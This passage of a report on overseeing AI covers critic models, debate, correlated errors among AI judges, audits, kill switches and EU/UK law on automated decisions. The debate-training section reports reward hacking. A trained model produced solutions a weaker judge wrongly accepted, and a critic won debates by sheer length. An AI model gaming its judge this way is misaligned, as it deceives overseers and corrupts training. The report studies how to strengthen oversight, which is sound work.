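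McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the critic had picked out the doubtful answers and because a persuasive but false critique can lead a rater to mark down a good answer. Still, some bad answers had probably entered the training data labelled as flawless.

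AI reviewers of scientific papers show a similar pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, but the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. An editor who used them would have to discard roughly one in six of their criticisms.

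### Giving people the cases where the AI rater is unsure

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, combined escalation with AI assistance. People and an AI judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web and gave a verdict up to 50 times per sentence. Its final rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

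Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several people 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain may be slightly too high.

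They then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only one clearly helped, which was showing people the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, without its conclusions. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, so the evidence did no harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

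When the uncertain sentences were decided by a majority vote of people who had been shown evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is one of the few cases where people have improved on a more accurate AI, and they had to judge only 15% of the sentences. Some of them had practised in earlier rounds, so the evidence may not fully explain the result. By a later round, unaided individuals had improved to 82.7% on the full set. In that round, evidence made no clear difference, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation would have to keep retesting the help it gives raters as the raters and the AI change.

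### Splitting a judgment into parts

People may be able to check a long answer if someone divides it into pieces that each need only a simple judgment. A reader who can't assess a 40-page report may still be able to compare one of its claims with the source it cites.

But small errors add up when a person checks an answer piece by piece. If they wrongly reject 2% of correct steps, they will object to something in 33% of correct 20-step answers (1 − 0.98²⁰). Checking the pieces also won't reveal what the answer left out, and a report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. DeepMind's fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, but people who saw that breakdown with the AI's verdicts still followed the AI when it was wrong.

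Another approach has people judge critiques instead of answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. A small AI model was right 46.1% of the time, and people working alone did worse. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued an AI's critique were right 56.3% of the time. These gains are encouraging, but the AI was wrong on more than half the questions, which left people far more to correct than a system that is right 98% of the time would.

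### Debate with human and AI judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The researchers who proposed this in 2018 hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would let a judge supervise debaters who knew much more than the judge did.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

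The gain is smaller than it looks. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for their mistaken beliefs on the topic. If the debate had only made them guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%. With roughly 90 judges, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. A vote among several judges, weighted by their confidence, reached 65.3%. Five commercial AI models correctly answered between 85% and 93% of the same kind of questions without any debate, so people with this help were still much less accurate than an AI alone.

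Among the AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. In an earlier test, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%. After debate, AI judges given human profiles scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people. A simple debate format did not help DeepMind's raters, perhaps because it gave them too much to read.

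The table compares people alone, AI alone and the two together in the tests that allow it.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in code | Least thorough | More thorough | About as thorough as the AI, with fewer false alarms |
| Fact-checking, with people taking the uncertain cases | 75.1% | 87.7% | 89.3% unaided, 91.3% with evidence |
| Exam mathematics, with people critiquing the AI's answers | Below the AI | 46.1% | 53.1% |
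| Scientific claims, with people judging a debate | 41.3% | 85–93% | 57.6% |

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text the judge can't read. But a larger gap in ability doesn't always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

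The best recent evidence for debate comes from training with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model rewarding the solutions it judged correct. Without debate, the model learned to produce solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic rewarded for exposing errors kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when training used the true answers.

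The judge could solve only 67% of the problems, so it helped train a model better than itself. But without a word limit, the critic would also have learned to fool the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. People in this arrangement set the rules of the debate and look for signs that one side is winning by trickery, rather than reading the solutions.

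### When models review one another

In the NOHARM study, which also tested physicians using AI, Wu and colleagues had leading models revise their own medical advice, revise another model's, or merge several answers into one. Teams of models did better than the best single model only when a strong model produced the final answer.

Using models from different developers also helped. With the same final reviewer and the same number of models, answers scored 2.6 points higher when a model revised another model's answer than when it revised its own. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google presumably made partly different mistakes. An AI grader scored the answers. The researchers had compared it with three physicians on 1,410 judgments, and it agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other.

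### Shared blind spots

The main objection to AI checking is that two models may miss the same errors, so their agreement proves little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between those mistakes. The share that both accept is

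p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of the invented service's 200 daily errors. If their misses are unrelated, two errors a day get past both. If the correlation is 0.3, about seven do. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would cut that to between five and six, while keeping it at 0.3 and halving each checker's miss rate would cut it to between three and four. Making the checkers more accurate can therefore help more than making them less alike.

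Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 openly available models. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

Large panels don't solve the problem. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as

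k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The best single model matched or beat the panel's majority vote. However, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so not every shared "error" was a clear mistake.

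*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the instructions didn't remove the shared errors. The problem may also get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds a similar trend, and also that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. However, better models make fewer errors overall, so a pair of them may still miss less than a pair of weaker ones.

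### Testing the checkers

Using checkers from different developers is worthwhile, as the NOHARM results show, but an organisation needs to measure how much protection it gets, which it can do directly by planting errors. Suppose staff plant 1,000 errors and each checker misses 100, with 40 missed by both. The second checker then catches 60 of the 100 that get past the first. A test of this size would bore human checkers, but it is easy to repeat with AI checkers after every update. McAleese and colleagues made their planted bugs harder by asking contractors to pick ones that a critic missed at least one time in three, but these bugs still differed from the ones models make naturally.

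People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. This check uses almost no resources, but it can't catch models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

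The strongest protection is still an expert audit of a small random sample. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of cases the experts have to label, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut that number by more than half when the AI judge is no more capable than the model it judges. An organisation that uses its best model to check that same model's work therefore still needs people, or real outcomes, to show whether the checks are right.

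### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people can be sure of an AI's result without judging its work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted only of code for a proof assistant called Lean, with no paper to read.

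In Lean, the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument are written in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument is or whether a person or an AI wrote the steps.

The proof is about 17 million lines long, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Reading one line every five seconds would take a person about 12 working years. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after its release. Faisal (2026), in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*, reports that they confirmed both the proof and the formal statement.

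People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean can't check that. Under the Riemann hypothesis, for example, all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If someone defined "non-trivial" so narrowly that no zeros qualified, a proof would be easy and valid but worthless. People have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This is a tiny part of the work, and mathematicians can do it even if they could never have found the proof.

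This control still required human labour, since people spent years building Lean and its library. Mathematicians also still have to work out from the code why the hypothesis is true, even though they know that it is.

Few other tasks allow this, because someone has to define a right answer exactly, in terms a computer can check. Whether a patient has pneumonia depends on the patient's lungs, and logic can't make up for a missing symptom or a bad scan. A good report or a fair hiring decision has no agreed formal definition. Software comes closer, since engineers can prove that a program always sorts a list correctly. But for most programs, nobody has written down everything they should do, and users often discover what they want only after trying the program.

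Many tasks have a part that a computer can check. If an AI draws up a hospital's staff rota, a simple program can confirm that it covers every shift and gives everyone the rest the law requires. The managers then only have to judge what the program can't check, such as whether a new nurse should spend a first night shift alone with another beginner.

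## Control through rules, limits and the power to stop

Before an AI draws up a hospital's rota, managers have to decide what counts as a good one, such as how much to favour low overtime costs over the shifts staff prefer. They can also stop using the AI altogether. These powers apply to the whole system, so managers can use them well without being better than the AI at drawing up rotas. They need to know the hospital's goals, what could go wrong and how the system has been performing.

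### Six powers over a system

Setting a system's aims includes deciding which errors it should try hardest to avoid. People can also limit what it may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides an AI agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A hospital could let an AI read prescription records and propose doses, but give it no way to send orders to the pharmacy. A bank could use separate software to block its payment AI once it has paid out $20,000 in a day, so that a fault can't cost more than that before someone investigates. Baum and Laux call this kind of advance control anticipatory oversight.

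An organisation can widen the limits in stages, as Utah planned to do with prescription renewals. If something goes wrong, people can suspend the system, restore an earlier version or replace it.

| Power | Who should decide | On what information | How fast | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set aims and error trade-offs | A governing board, with people the system affects | How much harm each kind of error does | Weeks or months | The old settings, in case the new ones do harm |
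| Limit what the system may do | Managers and security staff | What could go wrong, and how badly | Days to agree, then automatic | Someone to handle requests outside the limits |
| Grant autonomy in stages | Someone who doesn't profit from a wider rollout | Audits from the stage before | Months | Enough staff to go back a stage |
| Suspend the system | Any overseer on duty, or an automatic cut-off | Warning signs, without waiting for proof | Seconds to hours | Another way to do the work, or time to wait |
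| Restore an earlier version | Technical staff on duty | Signs that the trouble began with an update | Minutes to hours | A stored version that works with today's data |
| Replace the system | The governing board | Long-run results compared with the alternatives | Months | A tested successor and a contract that allows the switch |

An organisation can suspend an AI system only if something else can do the work. Suppose the invented service's error rate triples to 6% and an overseer suspends the AI. At five minutes a case, people would need 833 hours a day to decide the 10,000 requests, which would take more than 100 full-time staff. Even if the service had that many staff, and they matched the reviewer's unaided accuracy of 89.6%, errors would rise from 600 to 1,040 a day. On these figures, the overseer should leave the AI running until its error rate passes 10.4%, unless the new errors are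 more harmful than the old ones or the decisions can wait.

Restoring last month's version would do much better, since it should bring the error rate back to about 2%. But it helps only if an update caused the errors. If the service has changed its application form, the old version will probably fail on the new form too. An organisation can test its fallback by switching to it for an hour on an ordinary day.

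Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If a medical AI cancels a patient's old prescription and someone stops it before it issues the new one, the patient has neither. So the stop has to let the agent finish or undo its current step. It makes sense to let any overseer suspend a system, but to let only someone senior who knows what went wrong restart it.

### How many false alarms to accept

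An AI that reads screening scans can estimate each person's probability of having a disease, but somebody has to decide how high the probability must be to call someone back for tests. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 people in a screening programme have the disease. The hospital is considering three thresholds, and expects a more accurate AI next year.

| Threshold | Present AI: cases found | Present AI: false alarms | Better AI: cases found | Better AI: false alarms |
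|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 200 | 48 | 100 |
| Medium | 48 | 500 | 54 | 250 |
| Low | 51 | 1,100 | 57 | 700 |

With the present AI, moving from the high threshold to the medium one finds six more cases and causes 300 more false alarms, or 50 for each extra case. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one causes 200 more false alarms for each extra case. Someone who would accept at most 20 false alarms for each extra case should choose the high threshold, someone who would accept at most 100 should choose the medium one, and someone who would accept at most 300 should choose the low one.

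The better AI finds more cases with fewer false alarms at every threshold. Each extra case found now adds 25 false alarms at the first step and 150 at the second, so all three people should make the same choices as before and still disagree.

The rule for when to use a veto applies here too. If finding one case is worth k false alarms, the hospital should call back everyone whose probability of disease is above 1 / (k + 1), which is 4.8% for k = 20 and 0.3% for k = 300. A better AI improves the probabilities but can't determine k, which someone has to choose unless the AI makes no errors. Research can help by measuring how many false alarms lead to a biopsy and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment. Someone must then weigh a healthy person's needless biopsy against a sick person's late treatment, and people who agree on the facts can weigh these harms differently. An AI could predict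 what most patients would choose, but the hospital would still have to decide whether the majority's preference should apply to everyone else.

The same problem arises in deciding how much oversight is enough because, as Baum and Laux point out, there is no ground truth for "safe enough". If nobody at the hospital chooses a threshold, the developer's default applies, and the developer has decided for patients it will never meet. It would be better for the hospital's board to choose the threshold with patients and publish the choice and the reasons.

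### What European and British law require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and stop the system in a safe state.

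This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

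Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement.

Audits and limits on the system therefore meet much of Article 14. They probably aren't enough alone, because an overseer who only reads a monthly sample can't reverse an output in a particular situation. But the article only requires that overseers be able to override the AI, not that they do so whenever they disagree, so a hospital could train its overseers to override it rarely. A fixed limit on the number of vetoes, like the one that worked for vending machines, would be harder to defend.

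Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button" would be simple to use but might do little to reduce risk. Tests with planted errors would be more informative.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about individual decisions. It prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial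 public interest.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions. But a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

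So a lender can't be sure of escaping Article 22 by having an employee sign off each score. Staff who know that a score is more accurate than they are should usually follow it, but the more reliably they do so, the more the decision looks automated. This gives the lender an incentive to have staff overrule the score more often to prove that they matter, though evidence from bail courts and hiring suggests that many of those overrides would be wrong. Automating the decision under one of the exceptions and offering a proper appeal would do less damage.

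Baum and Laux argue that a person who rubber-stamps decisions could still satisfy the wording of Article 22, and that a well-prepared overseer under Article 14 may protect people better. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) says the European Commission has proposed moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text from national governments appeared to drop that change.

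Britain has already loosened its version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They generally allow automated decisions if people can learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

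Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the Bill would take away people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person's involvement is meaningful only if it comes before the decision takes effect and the person has authority to change it. A later audit doesn't qualify, but an organisation that relies on audits can accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, notes that other laws can also require human review, so public bodies may have further duties.

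| Rule | When it requires a person in each decision | When audit and system-level control can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification, with possible exemptions | For most of the duty, if overseers can also reverse single outputs |
| GDPR, Article 22 | For significant decisions outside the three exceptions | Within the exceptions, with human intervention on request |
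| UK rules since February 2026 | For significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, unless a condition such as explicit consent applies | For other significant decisions, with the safeguards |

### When an oversight duty protects the system

The researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that duties of human oversight can make matters worse. In his view, these duties assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. A government agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm because a human reviewer seems to deal with the risk. If the algorithm does harm, the agency can blame the reviewer. The duty therefore serves to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on this argument to criticise companies and officials who use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a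 system sound safe.

Human review did improve the results of Michigan's benefit-fraud software, so the first step of Green's argument is too strong if it means that reviewers never improve anything. But 44% of the fraud accusations were still wrong after review. A system that bad should not be in use at all, and a rule that only required human review would have allowed it.

Simply repealing these duties may not solve the problem, because an agency willing to run a bad algorithm with a reviewer might well run it without one. Green proposed making agencies justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start. This is control over the system, and it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective could partly achieve the same thing if regulators ask for measurements. They may find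 a lot to correct. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

A human reviewer can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely control. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame, although other people had designed the misleading light.

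Someone who reviews an AI's work can easily be blamed for an error they had little chance to prevent. Suppose an employer gives a reviewer 15 seconds per case and one of the approved cases ends in a death. An investigator who reads only that case, knowing how it ended, may find the error obvious, but the reviewer saw it among hundreds of others, nearly all of them correct. As with the conditions for effective oversight, blame should depend on what the person had the power and knowledge to prevent. The managers who set the 15-second limit should answer for it, as should those who chose the threshold and failed to provide a fallback. A dated record of who made these decisions would make it harder to shift the blame onto the reviewer, though a committee can still spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it.

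### The claim to a human hearing

All this treats oversight as a way to prevent errors and harm. Those who defend human decisions on grounds of dignity reply that people have a claim to a human hearing even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate. A prediction draws on how similar people have behaved, and the person concerned may want to explain why they are different. They may also think the rule itself is unfair in their case, and applying it more accurately would not make it fair.

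Less accurate decisions also wrong the people they affect. An applicant wrongly refused by a human official loses the same benefit as one wrongly refused by a machine. If every case must have a human decision, some people get a less accurate decision in exchange for a hearing they never wanted. A patient who would rather have the most accurate diagnosis shouldn't have to accept a worse one for the sake of their dignity. An appeal on request avoids this, because people who want a hearing can have one and the rest can keep the AI's decision.

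Appeals may even improve accuracy, because people who were wrongly refused have more reason to object. Suppose the invented service refuses 5,000 applications a day, 100 of them wrongly. If 60% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 4% of the rightly refused, there will be 60 + 196 = 256 appeals. The official who hears them is no more accurate than the reviewer. If the official recognises 70% of the wrong refusals and wrongly reverses 10% of the right ones, the appeals will correct 42 errors and create about 20.

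The same official lowered accuracy when reviewing everything, because only 2% of the AI's answers were wrong, whereas 23% of the appealed refusals are wrong. At the official's error rates, hearings improve accuracy whenever more than one appeal in eight is justified. If people appealed regardless of whether the refusal was right, the official would correct about four errors a day and create 25. At 20 minutes each, the 256 hearings would take about 85 hours, while hearing all 10,000 applicants would take more than 3,300.

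Appeals still leave many errors uncorrected. In the example, 40 wrongly refused applicants never appeal and 18 appeal and lose. The official at a hearing must also be able to consider what the applicant tells them and change the result, not just look at the same score again.

An appeal on request therefore seems to meet the claim for most everyday decisions, such as loans and benefits, if it is free and quick. It doesn't work when irreversible harm comes before the appeal, as when someone spends a week in jail waiting for a hearing. For detention, or for taking a child from its parents, the hearing should come before the decision takes effect. An optional appeal also can't satisfy people who believe that only a human should ever condemn another to punishment. Their objection doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is, so evidence about accuracy can't refute it.

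### Licensing an AI like a clinician

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose combining several of these powers in one legal scheme for medicine. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), they argue that regulators should license AI systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bressman, Shachar and Stern had already raised the idea of licensing medical AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025).

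Bergman explained the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, where clinicians would review a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for defined tasks in that setting. The licence might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not to prescribe. It would have to hand anything serious or outside its scope to a person. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

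Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme. Its certificates would bind the states, which could still make rules on matters such as supervision. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would instead leave licensing to each state and forbid rules that protect the economic interests of human practitioners.

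The time limit is one of the proposal's best features. A regulator has to show that something is wrong to withdraw an ordinary approval, but when a licence expires, the AI has to stop unless someone shows that it still works. The limited scope also partly answers John Whyte of the American Medical Association, who asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. A licence could exclude emergencies and still cover routine care.

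The exams are the weakest part. AI systems already beat physicians on many written cases, so a pass mark at the human median will probably exclude few of them. Exams also don't test abilities that examiners can take for granted in a human candidate, such as noticing that a patient looks frightened. Most of the protection would have to come from the supervised period, but Utah's pilot shows how hard it is to measure a small error rate when the reviewers also make mistakes. A licence would also need to cover a particular version of the AI, since an update can change its behaviour overnight, which rarely happens with a doctor.

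Suspending the licence could be harder still. A fault in a licensed AI could affect every clinic that uses it on the same day, whereas a bad doctor harms their own patients. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI could do the most good there, but if the regulator suspends it, the patients may have nobody to see, so the regulator may hesitate. As a condition of the licence, the new office could require a tested fallback, such as a contract with physicians who can take over by video, or a second licensed AI from another developer.
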